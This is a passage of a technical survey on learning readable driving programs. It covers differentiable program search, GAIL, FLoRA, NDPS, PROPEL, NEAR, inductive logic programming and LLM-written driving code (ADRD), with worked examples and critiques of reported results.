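For the cell above, random numbers of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 give sums of −0.88, −0.17 and −1.52, so the strict version chooses "follow". At a temperature of 1, the relaxed version returns weights of 0.28, 0.57 and 0.15, a mixture of all three operations. At 0.1, it gives "follow" a weight of 0.999. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes how the weights become one-hot as the temperature approaches zero and equal as it grows.

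The gradient of the relaxed version divides by the temperature, so the temperature cannot be set to zero there. Hu, Xie and colleagues point out that a gradient based on ∇ log p does not need the relaxation, so they could take the temperature to zero in that formula instead. Sun and colleagues follow the same derivation, introducing the Gumbel-softmax vector and then taking the limit, which leaves a real program with one operation per cell.

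For image networks, the main benefit of selecting one operation at a time was saving memory, since a mixture of n candidates takes about n times as much as a single one. A driving program is small enough that memory is hardly a concern, but selection still helps because some driving operations cannot sensibly be mixed. For example, a car that is 57 per cent following and 15 per cent catching up is not in any phase that the language defines. Sun and colleagues say that this selection made it possible to search over logical operations.

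Drawing single operations also avoids a gap between the program that the search trains and the program it returns. This gap can be wide in image recognition, where networks found by Single Path One-Shot, a rival method, were 68.2 per cent accurate at the end of the search and needed retraining to reach 74.3 per cent. The network that DSNAS chose from about a trillion possibilities was 74.4 per cent accurate without retraining.

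The same gap appears in programs with if-else tests. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) examines a method that trains a weighted mixture of programs and afterwards keeps only the most likely one. On a simulated four-legged robot, performance dropped suddenly at that point because the deleted branches had contributed to it, and a further training period as long as the first did not restore it. The paper proposes penalising uncertainty about the program's structure during training, measured by its entropy H, so that the mixture is almost a single program before extraction. It proves that the share of probability lost in extraction is at most H, so with an entropy of 0.05, extraction discards no more than 5 per cent.

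### The trouble with if-else

In a chain of twelve cells, a parameter in the third cell affects the loss only through the nine that follow. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all nine, so a single slope of zero makes the gradient zero for every earlier parameter. Sun and colleagues therefore require every operation to be differentiable.

Gradient descent cannot tune the threshold in an ordinary if-else test, because a small change to the threshold usually leaves the program's output unchanged. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 32 metres behind another car at the same speed. Its program slows to 16 m/s if the gap in metres is less than 1.5 times the speed, and otherwise holds 20 m/s. The threshold is 30 metres, so the program returns 20. A human driver slowed to 16, so the coefficient should rise, but raising it to 1.51 moves the threshold only to 30.2 metres and the program still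 returns 20. The slope with respect to the coefficient is zero, so gradient descent does not change it.

The usual repair, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains in general form, is to replace the yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The program then runs both branches and averages them:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.5 \cdot \text{speed} - \text{gap})/k}}, \qquad \text{target} = 16\,w + 20\,(1-w)$$

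If the width k is 4 metres, w is 0.38 and the target is 18.5 m/s. Raising the coefficient to 1.6 now lowers the target to 18.0 m/s, closer to the human's speed, so gradient descent can use the change in error to adjust the coefficient.

The soft test gives a target of 18.5 m/s, which appears in neither branch of the rule, so someone who reads "if the gap is under 30 metres, drive at 16, otherwise 20" would not expect it. A narrower curve behaves more like the written rule. With a width of 0.4 metres the target is 19.97, but the slope is then close to zero except within a metre or two of the threshold, so gaps outside that range again give gradient descent almost no signal for adjusting the threshold. A developer can also train with the soft test and deploy the hard one, but then the deployed program differs from the one that was trained.

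Sun and colleagues state that all their operations are differentiable, but their main paper does not explain how this works for the logical ones. Their right-turn program contains strict tests such as `DistanceIntersection < d0`, and it isn't clear whether the car ran these tests or sigmoids that the paper writes as strict tests. The output has a similar problem, since `Query` returns the index of a waypoint, which is a whole number and so can't change smoothly.

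### An objective learned from human driving

Gradient descent needs a loss to minimize. The simplest is the distance between the program's decision and the human's in each recorded scene. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) explains that this kind of copying is weak because small errors compound. A car that drifts slightly to the right soon reaches positions that no human recorded, where it has no example to copy, and drifts further.

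Their alternative, known as GAIL, judges the driving that results when the program controls the car. A second neural network, the discriminator, receives a scene s and a decision a, and returns a number D between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that the pair probably came from the program, and a value near 0 that it probably came from a human. The two have opposite objectives:

$$\min_{\text{program}}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{program}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big]$$

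Ho and Ermon's full version also has a term that can reward varied behaviour, which Sun and colleagues leave out. Training the discriminator raises this expression, and training the program lowers it. For the program, a decision with D = 0.2 (log D = −1.61) is therefore better than one with D = 0.9 (log D = −0.11). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the end point, at which the discriminator returns 0.5 for everything because it cannot distinguish the program's decisions from the ones it imitates.

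The cost of a decision is the sum of log D over the rest of the drive, so a lane position that looks human now but leads to clumsy braking five seconds later still scores badly. Because log D is always negative, each extra moment of driving lowers this cost. Unless the implementation compensates, a slow drive therefore scores better than a quick one of the same quality.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a humanoid figure walk. It nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On the humanoid task it matched the expert, while direct copying never got past 60 per cent. However, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the simulation as learning from a known reward. A car cannot gather that experience on public roads, because a half-trained program would make dangerous mistakes.

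Sun and colleagues keep the discriminator and replace the neural driver with the program. They therefore do not have to write an objective by hand, although the discriminator is itself a network that nobody can read. GAIL's update for θ uses the probability of each decision, but Sun and colleagues describe their program as a set of deterministic modules, which do not assign such probabilities. The standard fix is to add random noise to the program's outputs during training, but they do not say whether they did. Human drivers also produce steering and pedal movements, whereas the program produces target waypoints, so one has to be converted into the other before the discriminator can compare them.

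### Two limits on each step

The discriminator's output is noisy, and it changes as training goes on. A large step based on a poor estimate could ruin a program that had been driving well. GAIL already limits how far the driver's behaviour can move in one update, and Sun and colleagues add a second limit for the structure:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}(\cdot|s)\big) \le \delta_1, \qquad D_{KL}\big(P_{\alpha_{old}}(Z)\,\|\,P_{\alpha}(Z)\big) \le \delta_2$$

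D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For old probabilities p and new probabilities q, it is the sum of p log(p/q), which is zero if nothing has changed. The first limit applies to the program's decisions in a given scene, and the second applies to the algorithm's probabilities of drawing different programs. Decisions and program probabilities need separate limits because changing an operation can alter the driving far more than slightly changing a coefficient.

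In the three-operation example, the update from (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) to (0.560, 0.235, 0.205) has a divergence of 0.012. If δ₂ were 0.01, the algorithm would have to shorten the step by about 8 per cent. With twelve independent cells, the divergences add up, and δ₂ limits their total. Sun and colleagues give no values for either limit in their main paper.

Put together, the training loop is:

```
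initialise parameters θ, scores α and discriminator weights w
repeat until converged:
  1. draw one operation for each of the 12 cells
  2. connect the operations into a program
  3. let the program drive in the simulator, and record
     each scene and decision
  4. adjust w so that D rises on the program's driving
     and falls on the human driving
  5. use log D as the cost, and adjust θ within limit δ1
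  6. compute the cost C of each drawn operation,
     and adjust α within limit δ2
```

The published listing explicitly applies a limit only in step 5. The problem statement includes the limit in step 6 but gives no procedure for enforcing it. One program trained this way on three scenarios had collisions in 4 to 20 per cent of trials, with the highest rate in a fourth scenario not used in training.

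### FLoRA: learning the rules that judge a plan

Gradient descent can also learn a smaller part of the driving system. Many planners propose several trajectories and score them to choose one. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) leaves the proposals to an existing planner and learns the scoring rules. It uses data from Singapore, Pittsburgh, Boston and part of Las Vegas in nuPlan, a large set of recorded real-world driving with a simulator.

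The programs are built from 83 predicates, which are tests whose result lies between −1 (clearly false) and 1 (clearly true). Sixty-three describe conditions, such as approaching a stop sign, and 20 describe the plan, such as whether the car stops. A language model helped design the predicates, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each predicate can contain thresholds that the search adjusts. For example, `Comfortable` compares the plan's acceleration in four directions with four limits and takes the smallest margin.

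FLoRA combines the predicates in temporal logic, which adds "always" and "eventually" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Each operator becomes an operation on numbers. If a predicate has the values 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 at three moments of a plan, "always" takes the minimum, −0.1, and "eventually" takes the maximum, 0.5. "And" and "or" are the minimum and maximum of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. Training uses smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum.

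The learnable structure has three kinds of layer. Temporal layers apply "always", "eventually" or neither to each predicate. A propositional layer forms every possible pair of predicates (3,403 for the full set), joins the members of each pair with "and" or "or", and can negate either or both members. An aggregation layer combines the pairs into one formula. A softmax over adjustable weights selects each operator, and a number between −1 and 1 controls each negation.

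Unlike Neuro-Symbolic Program Search, FLoRA mixes the options throughout training and keeps only the strongest when it extracts the rules, so the mixture and the extracted rules can give different results. Suppose a gate gives "and" a weight of 0.7 and "or" a weight of 0.3, and its two inputs are 0.6 and −0.2. The mixture scores 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.04, which is acceptable, but the extracted rule uses only "and" and scores −0.2, a violation. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often this happens or how much the driving scores change when the extracted rules replace the mixture.

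When the data contain only good driving and training only rewards formulas for scoring it highly, the best formula is one that is always true, such as "the car is in its lane or it is not". Xiong and colleagues counter this with two steady pressures, one that tightens every threshold slightly at each step and another that favours "and" over "or". In ten runs on car-following scenes, every rule was trivial when either pressure was removed, and none was with the chosen settings. Because the data contain no bad driving to mark the boundary, how strict the rules are depends partly on how strong the pressures are.

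The learned comfort limits were close to those from a study of passengers. For forward acceleration, for instance, the limit was 1.1 m/s² instead of 1.23. All four limits were somewhat stricter than the study's, as expected from the tightening. The limit for acceleration to the right was 0.95 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.51 across five runs. Xiong and colleagues attribute such variation to differences between streets and cities. But if the five runs used the same recordings, the spread shows that training can produce very different thresholds from the same data.

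Three of the extracted rules are:

```
always InDrivable
always SafeTTC    ->  always Comfortable
not SpeedLimit    ->  eventually Overtaking
```

The first rule keeps the car on the drivable surface. In the second, `SafeTTC` means the time to collision is safe, so the rule permits harsh braking only in an emergency. Every plan with an unsafe time to collision also satisfies this rule, so some other rule has to penalise those plans. The third allows the car to break the speed limit as long as it overtakes someone. Human drivers do this, though traffic law generally makes no such exception. A reader can find the rule and delete it. The full set has 124 rules.

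The proof that the structure can express any rule of the form "if all these conditions hold, then do this" contains a mistake. It joins "if A then stop" and "if B then stop" with "and", which produces "if A or B, then stop". If A is a red light and B is a stop line, the car would have to stop at every stop line, whatever the colour of the light. Joining the two with "or" gives the intended rule, "if A and B, then stop", but training pushes the joining operators towards "and".

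Xiong and colleagues tested the rules in nuPlan's simulator, where the score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, rule-following, progress and comfort. They compared them with expert-written rules from a planner called PDM and with a neural network that scores trajectories. All three chose from the same 15 proposals. Other cars either replayed their recorded movements or reacted to the test car:

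| Scoring method | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FLoRA | 0.92 | 0.93 |

FLoRA's lead over the expert rules is small and not uniform. With recorded traffic, it scored higher in five of nine scenario types and lower in two, including car following. Near pedestrians and cyclists, it scored higher than the expert rules in recorded traffic (0.93 against 0.87) but slightly lower in reactive traffic (0.87 against 0.89). Its advantage grew with a cruder proposal method, to 0.89 against 0.83. The number of proposals had a larger effect than the choice between learned and expert rules, since going from 3 to 15 proposals raised FLoRA's score from 0.81 to 0.92.

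These scores also depend on information that no real car has. In both training and testing, the scorer received the other vehicles' recorded movements for the next four seconds. A deployed version would have to use predictions instead.

Hand-written planners have meanwhile improved. *RAD-LAD* (2026) extends a version of PDM without any learned components and raises its score on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes from about 75 to 80.5 out of 100. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 70.8. Xiong and colleagues did not test on these scenes, so it is unknown whether learned scoring rules would still beat the best hand-written ones.

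*EvoPlan* (2026) makes more limited use of rules mined from nuPlan. The rules require the car to stop at red lights, keep minimum distances and times to collision, and obey speed caps that depend on the lane. The driving policy chooses one of four commands, such as accelerate or brake, and the system simulates a short stretch of driving for each of the four. If the chosen command would break a rule and the danger is imminent, the system replaces it with another.

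## Discrete search guided by a neural network or by examples

A program search can also keep the tests in a program strict and enumerate candidates, writing out one program after another, fitting the constants of each and keeping the best. The search then scores the exact program the car will run, so there is no soft version to convert afterwards.

The drawback is that scoring a racing program by its reward takes a lot of computation, because each combination of structure and constants has to be tested by driving. The reward is also a poor guide to what to try next, since a slightly higher steering coefficient may change nothing for most of a lap and then send the car into a wall. When Verma and colleagues searched this way in TORCS for twelve hours, they found a slow program for the easier track and none that could finish a lap of Aalborg. Their method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS),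 gives the search an easier objective.

### Copying a neural teacher

NDPS first trains a neural driver by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in the simulator and gradually favours those that earn reward. The reward depends on the car's speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the centre line. The resulting network drives fast, but it has three layers of 600 units and nobody can read it. The search then looks for a readable program P whose actions are close to those of this neural teacher N:

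$$d(P) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert P(h) - N(h) \rVert$$

Here H is a set of recorded sensor histories. The distance is easier to minimise than the reward is to maximise, because the teacher supplies a target action for every moment of the lap, whereas the reward adds up the effects of thousands of actions. The procedure is:

```
train the neural teacher
let the teacher drive one lap, and record readings and actions in H
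build a pool of programs that imitate the teacher,
    and start from the one that earns the most reward
repeat until the reward stops rising:
  1. let the current program drive one lap
  2. run the teacher on the readings from that lap,
     and add the readings and the teacher's actions to H
  3. generate programs with a similar structure
  4. fit the constants of each to the teacher's actions
  5. keep the program closest to the teacher, and measure its reward
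```

In step 3, the algorithm replaces the constants in the current program with blanks, deletes some parts and generates replacements using the rules of the racing template, trying shorter versions first. Step 4 fills in the blanks by Bayesian optimisation. This method tries a few settings of the constants, builds a statistical model that predicts the distance for untried settings, and then tries a setting for which the prediction is promising or uncertain. It needs no gradient, so it can handle programs with if-else tests.

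Verma and colleagues also tried a solver that treats each recorded action as a constraint on the constants. It did better than Bayesian optimisation on three simple control games with two or three possible actions, but did not scale to steering and acceleration, which can take any value in a range.

Step 2 matters because a good teacher never gets into trouble. In an invented example, p is the car's position relative to the centre line, and the teacher's lap contains only positions between −0.1 and 0.1, where it steers by −p. Two programs match it perfectly:

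```
A:  steer = -p
B:  if p > 0.2 or p < -0.2 then steer = -2p, else steer = -p
```

The search would return A, which is shorter. Suppose that A takes a bend too fast and the car slides out to 0.5, where the teacher and B would both steer by −1.0 but A steers by −0.5. Once this state is added to H, A's distance from the teacher is 0.5 and B's is still zero. Without the added states, NDPS found no program that could complete a lap on either track. The idea of adding states comes from DAgger, a 2011 imitation-learning algorithm, and it addresses the same problem of compounding errors that led Ho and Ermon to their discriminator.

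The reward still determines where the search starts and when it stops. Verma and colleagues found the result quite sensitive to the starting program. If two programs' lap times are within a second of each other, their method keeps the one with fewer if-statements, because the car's starting position alone can change the lap time by that much.

A program can be compared with a teacher on recorded states without any driving, which leaves more computing time for the search. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) uses that time to run larger searches in a more general language, although it demonstrates the method on swinging up a pendulum rather than driving.

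### When no program can match the teacher

The teacher in NDPS learns without regard to what the language can express. Suppose the teacher passes an obstacle in the middle of the road two metres to the left when it approaches from the left and two metres to the right when it approaches from the right, but the language allows only one sideways target for every approach. If both approaches are equally common, the target with the smallest average squared distance from the teacher is zero, which is straight into the obstacle. With unsquared distances, every target from two metres left to two metres right scores the same, including those that hit the obstacle. The language can express the safe program "always pass on the left", but a search that only imitates the teacher would not favour it under either measure.

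Rajabpour and colleagues define the representation gap as a program's inability to represent the teacher's policy. They credit the term to Qiu and Zhu's *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (2022), which describes the resulting "significant performance gap" between the program and the teacher. As the obstacle example shows, some of that loss is avoidable, because the language may contain a much better program than the one that imitates the teacher most closely.

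Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid the loss by keeping the teacher close to the programs. Their algorithm, PROPEL, starts from a program π and trains a network f that adds a small correction to the program's actions. It then searches for the program closest to the corrected driver, discards the network, and repeats:

$$h_t(s) = \pi_{t-1}(s) + \lambda f_t(s), \qquad \pi_t \approx \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \lVert \pi - h_t \rVert^2$$

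Π is the set of programs that the language allows, s is the state of the car, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, keeps the correction small. Ordinary gradient methods train the network, so the program does not have to be differentiable. The second step is a projection, like moving a point in space to the nearest point on a surface. PROPEL does this by imitation, in the style of NDPS.

In the obstacle example, PROPEL might start from a program that always aims half a metre to the left and clips the obstacle. The nearest improvement is to aim a little further left from both approaches. A single target can express that change, so the projection loses nothing, and after a few rounds the car clears the obstacle.

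NDPS amounts to a single projection from a fixed teacher, and it inherits the teacher's failures. Verma and colleagues trained 25 drivers on each of five tracks. The share that crashed was the same for the neural teachers and for the NDPS programs that imitated them, ranging from 24 per cent on the easiest track to 92 per cent on the hardest. With PROPEL, between 4 and 16 per cent crashed.

Some of that advantage comes from the starting point. PROPEL began with a simple hand-written controller that drove slowly but never crashed. When it started from a neural driver instead, it also failed on several tracks. The acceleration program printed in the paper has the same structure as the one NDPS found for Aalborg and almost the same target engine speeds, but it counts the car as centred within a band eleven times as wide.

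The paper also proves a bound on how far PROPEL's programs fall short of the best program in the language, averaged over T rounds:

$$O\left(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \varepsilon} + \beta\right)$$

The gradient estimates have noise σ and bias β, and ε is the error in the projection. More rounds shrink only the 1/T term, so if the search regularly misses the closest program, further training does not remove the resulting shortfall. The proof assumes that the cost is convex, so the average of two drivers never costs more than the average of their costs. The obstacle breaks this assumption, because passing on the left and passing on the right are both safe, but their average is a collision. The bound therefore explains why the method is reasonable but guarantees little about driving in traffic.

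Inala and colleagues' search for parking programs also adapts the teacher to the program. As Rajabpour and colleagues describe it, the teacher is a set of action sequences rather than a neural network, and the algorithm optimises these sequences both for success at the task and for closeness to the current state machine. The algorithm then groups the actions into modes and searches for the conditions that switch between them.

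Qiu and Zhu train without a teacher. They put adjustable weights on the rules of the grammar, mix all the programs up to a certain depth and train the mixture directly on the reward. This relaxes the program structure again, so they have to extract a single program at the end and then retrain its constants.

### A network in place of the missing code

NDPS can score only complete programs, so the search must complete a program in many different ways to establish that its first choice was bad. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces NEAR, a method that scores unfinished programs too. NEAR puts a neural network wherever code is missing, trains the network together with the constants in the finished part, and measures the remaining error. If the error stays high even with a flexible network in the gaps, no code is likely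 to lower it.

The search adds this error to the cost of the code written so far:

$$f(u) = g(u) + h(u), \qquad h(u) = \min_{\theta,\,\omega}\; \zeta(u, \theta, \omega)$$

For an unfinished program u, g is the sum of the costs of the grammar rules used so far, which penalises long programs. ζ is the prediction error with constants θ and network weights ω. NEAR can use the score f in A*, a standard search algorithm that always continues from the candidate with the lowest f and stops when that candidate is complete.

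An invented language for predicting whether a driver will brake shows the procedure. It has three tests, each with a fitted threshold: the gap is short (`close`), the gap is shrinking fast (`closing`), and the car itself is fast (`fast`). A program may contain at most two tests, and each rule costs 0.05. Question marks stand for missing code:

```
?
├─ close                  0.05 + error 0.20    = 0.25
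├─ closing                0.05 + error 0.25    = 0.30
├─ fast                   0.05 + error 0.35    = 0.40
├─ close or ?             0.05 + network 0.18  = 0.23
└─ close and ?            0.05 + network 0.06  = 0.11   continue here
    ├─ close and closing  0.10 + error 0.08    = 0.18   return this
    └─ close and fast     0.10 + error 0.15    = 0.25
```

A* completes `close and ?` first because it has the lowest score in the first row of branches, 0.11. One of the resulting programs scores 0.18, lower than every branch still open, so the search stops. It never completes `close or ?`, because that branch scores 0.23 even with a network filling the gap, and a short test there should not score lower than the network.

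The reasoning is valid as long as h never overestimates how much finishing the program adds to the final score, a property called admissibility. A large, well-trained network should have this property because it can imitate any code that might fill the gap, but real training can fall short. If poor training had given `close and ?` a network error of 0.22 instead of 0.06, its score would have been 0.27, and the search would have returned `close` at 0.25 and missed the better program. Shah and colleagues prove that when h overestimates by at most ε, the returned program's score is at most ε higher than the best program's. In this example, h overestimates by 0.09 and the returned program's score is 0.07 higher than the best. Nobody can measure ε directly for a real language, because that would require knowing the best way to finish every partial program.

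The NEAR paper tested its programs on labelling recordings of mice, fruit flies and basketball players, not on driving. Labelling is an easier setting than control, where a wrong output, such as a bad steering command, changes what happens next. At identifying which basketball player had the ball, programs found with NEAR and A* were 90.6 per cent accurate, compared with 84.4 per cent for plain enumeration and 94.5 per cent for a neural network. On the fruit flies, they reached 87.2 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent for the best rival search and 96.3 per cent for the network.

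Shah and colleagues also varied the penalty on long programs. With a heavy penalty, the program for detecting when one mouse sniffs another used only the animals' positions in the cage. It predicted a sniff when the intruding mouse was near the right-hand side and both were near the bottom. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real sniffs found with the share of predicted sniffs that were real, was 0.22. With a lighter penalty, the search returned a program that also used speeds and the distance between the mice. That program scored 0.46, nearly the network's 0.48, but Shah and colleagues found it harder to interpret. Anyone who reads the short program can see that it relies on the wrong evidence, but choosing programs for their brevity risks selecting ones like it.

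### Highway rules from labelled scenes

Inductive logic programming, an older technique, derives rules from examples without a neural network. The developer supplies the conditions that may appear in a rule, background knowledge about them, and scenes in which the rule's conclusion is true or false. The algorithm looks for a rule that covers every scene where the conclusion is true and none where it is false. *Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Sharifi and Fallah, 2023) applies this technique to highway driving. An expanded 2025 version of the paper adds more baselines and tests.

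The language divides the car's surroundings into eight sectors, such as front, left and back-right. Conditions for each sector test whether a vehicle is there and whether that vehicle is faster than the car, slower, or within 5 km/h of the car's speed. Other conditions test whether there is a lane on each side and whether the vehicles in front and behind are at least 15 metres away.

The search uses a program called Popper, which learns from failed rules. Suppose it is looking for scenes in which moving right would cause a crash, and tries "the right sector is occupied". This rule misses scenes in which the sector is empty but lies off the road. Adding conditions can only make a rule cover fewer scenes, so Popper discards every version of this rule with extra conditions. If a rule covers a scene in which moving right is safe, it is too broad, and Popper discards the still broader versions.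 The search found each of ten rules within about four seconds. Some of them, in words, are:

```
moving right is fatal   if  the right sector is occupied or off the road
moving right is risky   if  a faster vehicle is behind on the right,
                            or a slower one is ahead on the right
moving left is better   if  there is a vehicle in front,
                            and left and front-left are free
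catch up                if  there is no vehicle in front
follow                  if  there is a vehicle in front at a safe distance
brake                   if  there is a slower vehicle in front
                            at an unsafe distance
```

Hand-written code combines the rules by removing fatal actions, keeping risky ones only as a last resort, and then picking the better of the remaining lanes. Popper handles continuous numbers poorly, so the developers also wrote the acceleration formulas by hand. The search determines only which of three phases applies, an arrangement modelled on that of Sun and colleagues.

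Every rule fits its own examples perfectly, but together the rules leave some situations uncovered. Suppose the car is travelling at 110 km/h, 10 metres behind another at 106 km/h. None of the three rules applies, although the cars are closing at about a metre per second. The car should not catch up because there is a vehicle in front, should not follow because the distance is unsafe, and should not brake because a vehicle less than 5 km/h slower does not count as slower. The hand-written code may cover this case, but neither version of the paper describes how.

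The word "imitation" in the method's name needs some qualification, because the examples are scenes that the researchers constructed and a human labelled. In the 2023 version, most rules have 1,024 examples. If every combination of conditions occurs equally often, the rule for a fatal move to the right is true in three quarters of them (768), the rule for preferring the left lane in an eighth (128), and the rule for preferring the right lane in a thirty-second (32). The reported numbers of true examples match these exactly. The most likely explanation is that the labeller already had these rules in mind and the search recovered them. The 2025 version acknowledges that rules are hard to extract from recordings of real drivers, who act differently in similar situations, and that no independent expert checked the ten rules.

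For the driving tests, a virtual car drove among recorded traffic from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The three baselines were a plain neural network that copies recorded lane changes, a network that predicts a range of possible actions, and GAIL. Training them took 13 to 20 hours. All of them learned from traffic in one direction only. Each method then drove 100 stretches of 2,100 metres with at least five random seeds, with these results for the symbolic rules:

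| Test | Drives without a collision |
|---|---|
| highD, direction used to train the baselines | 100% |
| highD, opposite direction | 98% |
| US-101, a busier American freeway | 96% |

*Symbolic Imitation Learning* reports that the baselines had significantly lower success rates than its symbolic rules. The rules also produced the highest average speed, 116.1 km/h, just ahead of GAIL's 115.1. In the smaller test by Sharifi and Fallah, the plain network collided in 6 of 50 drives in the familiar direction and 8 of 50 in the other, while the rules had no collisions in either direction. The recorded vehicles cannot react to the virtual car, so some collisions from behind were unavoidable. For the American test, the researchers also removed some traffic to make room.

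The comparison with the plain network is uneven because that network received the positions of the eight surrounding vehicles and the car's own speed, but not the speeds of the other vehicles. It could not tell from a single scene whether a car in the next lane was approaching quickly, which is what the rules for risky lane changes test. The result supports giving a driving system the right inputs and explicit safety rules at least as much as it supports symbolic learning.

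The 2025 version also tests the method with some labels wrong, and concludes that it is brittle. With 2 per cent of labels flipped, the rule for preferring the right lane covered only 62 per cent of the scenes labelled true, and with 20 per cent flipped it covered 12 per cent. But the correct rule would score almost the same on these labels. Flipping 2 per cent of 1,024 labels leaves about 31 of the 32 genuine examples and adds about 20 false ones, so the correct rule covers 31 of 51, or 61 per cent. With 20 per cent flipped, it covers 26 of 224, or 12 per cent. The same calculation reproduces the figures for the left lane. The drop therefore seems to come from scoring the rule against wrong labels, and the experiment does not establish that the rules themselves got worse.

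### Where the network goes

These methods use networks for different jobs, and most of them discard the network before the car drives:

| Method | Network's job during the search | Network in the finished program |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-Symbolic Program Search | Judges whether a decision looks human | None |
| NDPS | Supplies actions to copy | None |
| PROPEL | Corrects the current program slightly | None |
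| NEAR | Fills in for missing code | None |
| Symbolic Imitation Learning | No network | None |
| Qiu and Zhu's method | No teacher | Possible, as a primitive |

How much the network still influences the program after it is discarded depends on the method. In NDPS, the constants are chosen to match the actions of a teacher network, so the only available reason for a coefficient of 3.97 is that it brought the program close to a network nobody can interpret. In NEAR, the networks affect which programs the search tries, but the constants in the returned program come from labelled data. Rules from inductive logic programming are the easiest to trace, because an auditor who doubts one can look up the labelled scenes that support it and dispute their labels.

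A readable program can still contain neural networks, as in the last row of the table. Qiu and Zhu demonstrate their method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The program has three branches, and each combines skills such as "move up" and "move right" in fixed proportions. A reader can work out where in the maze the robot will turn, but each skill is a separately trained neural network, and the program doesn't specify how the robot moves its legs. The language of Shah and colleagues could also include neural networks, but they restricted it to weighted sums of the inputs so that people could interpret the programs.

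## Driving programs written and revised by language models

The searches described so far need a small language. A large language model can instead write a whole program at once in Python, a general-purpose language, because its training text included a lot of code and many descriptions of driving. Since 2025, researchers have used such models in place of the enumerator. A simulator still runs each candidate, and the result guides the next attempt. NDPS uses a distance from the teacher or a reward, but a language model can also use a written account of how the car crashed.

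### ADRD: plan, code, crash, revise

*ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, in three roles. As the Planner, the model receives a verbal description of the road, a list of traffic rules and a driving style such as "conservative" or "aggressive", and writes tactics in English. Each tactic has a name, a condition for use, a priority and a series of steps. For instance, "Active Lane Change Operation" applies when the car is much closer to the vehicle ahead than the safe distance and the gap is closing fast. The car checks for room in the lane to its left, or to its right if it is already in the leftmost lane, and moves over if that is safe. Otherwise, it switches to "Conservative Deceleration".

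As the Coder, the model turns the tactics into a Python function, a decision tree that can contain dozens of tests. The function receives facts about the road and the surrounding vehicles and returns one of five actions: keep the current speed and lane, speed up, slow down, move left or move right. The function then controls a vehicle in a simulator. After a collision, the model acts as the Summarizer and receives the recent movements of all vehicles, along with the tactics and the code. It attributes the crash to either the tactics or the code and writes advice for the role at fault.

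Suppose the car pulls out in front of a faster vehicle approaching from behind. If the tactic never mentioned vehicles behind, the Planner has to add them. If the tactic did mention them but the function checks only their distance, not their speed, the Coder has to repair the function. This division could also help an auditor, who can compare the code with a written intention, which the earlier methods do not provide. However, the intention is loose, because "much closer" and "fast" have no numerical meaning until the Coder picks thresholds. ADRD has no separate step that fits those thresholds to data.

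### Twenty-five seconds without brakes

Zeng and colleagues tested the finished functions in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator, with one decision per second and 20 random scenarios in each of three settings. They compared ADRD with DiLu, which queries the same o3-mini at every decision and reminds it of three similar past situations, and with a neural network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The average time each drove safely was:

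| Setting | ADRD | DiLu | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 25.15 s | 23.00 s | 10.90 s |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 16.75 s | 16.00 s | 8.60 s |
| 6 lanes, density 3.0 | 13.55 s | 10.10 s | 5.50 s |

The poor result in the PPO column is only weak evidence of the limits of reinforcement learning, although Zeng and colleagues take it as a sign of them. The network started with no knowledge of roads and trained for 90,000 steps, which is 25 hours of driving at one decision per second. The result suggests that a language model needs less practice in the simulator, but not that the resulting program drives better than a well-trained network.

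DiLu is a more useful comparison because it uses the same language model. In the middle setting, ADRD's average lead of 0.75 seconds adds up to 15 seconds over all 20 drives, which one lucky drive could explain. The lead is substantial only in the densest traffic, and the paper doesn't report the spread needed to judge how reliable it is. The difference in computing time is much clearer. DiLu took 12 to 14 seconds per decision, in which a car at 20 m/s would cover about 250 to 290 metres, while ADRD's function took less than a microsecond. So a program written once seems to drive no worse than a language model consulted every second, and only the program is fast enough for a car.

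Neither method drove well. Each drive ended at a dangerous event, such as a collision, or at a time limit that the paper does not state. If the limit was the same in every setting, it was at least 25.15 seconds, the average length of a drive in the lightest traffic. The 20 ADRD drives in the densest traffic lasted 271 seconds in total, so at most ten of them can then have reached the limit, and at least ten ended in a dangerous event.

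It is hard to tell how many of those endings were the program's fault, because the simulated car cannot stop. It has five speeds from 20 to 40 m/s, and the command to slow down does nothing at the lowest. A car at 20 m/s behind slower traffic, with vehicles on both sides, will hit something whatever its program does. The Planner's instructions state that braking is impossible and that it should consider changing lanes when slowing down is not enough. A real driver would often brake in those situations, so tactics refined in this simulator would need rewriting for a real car.

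### Evolving a population of programs

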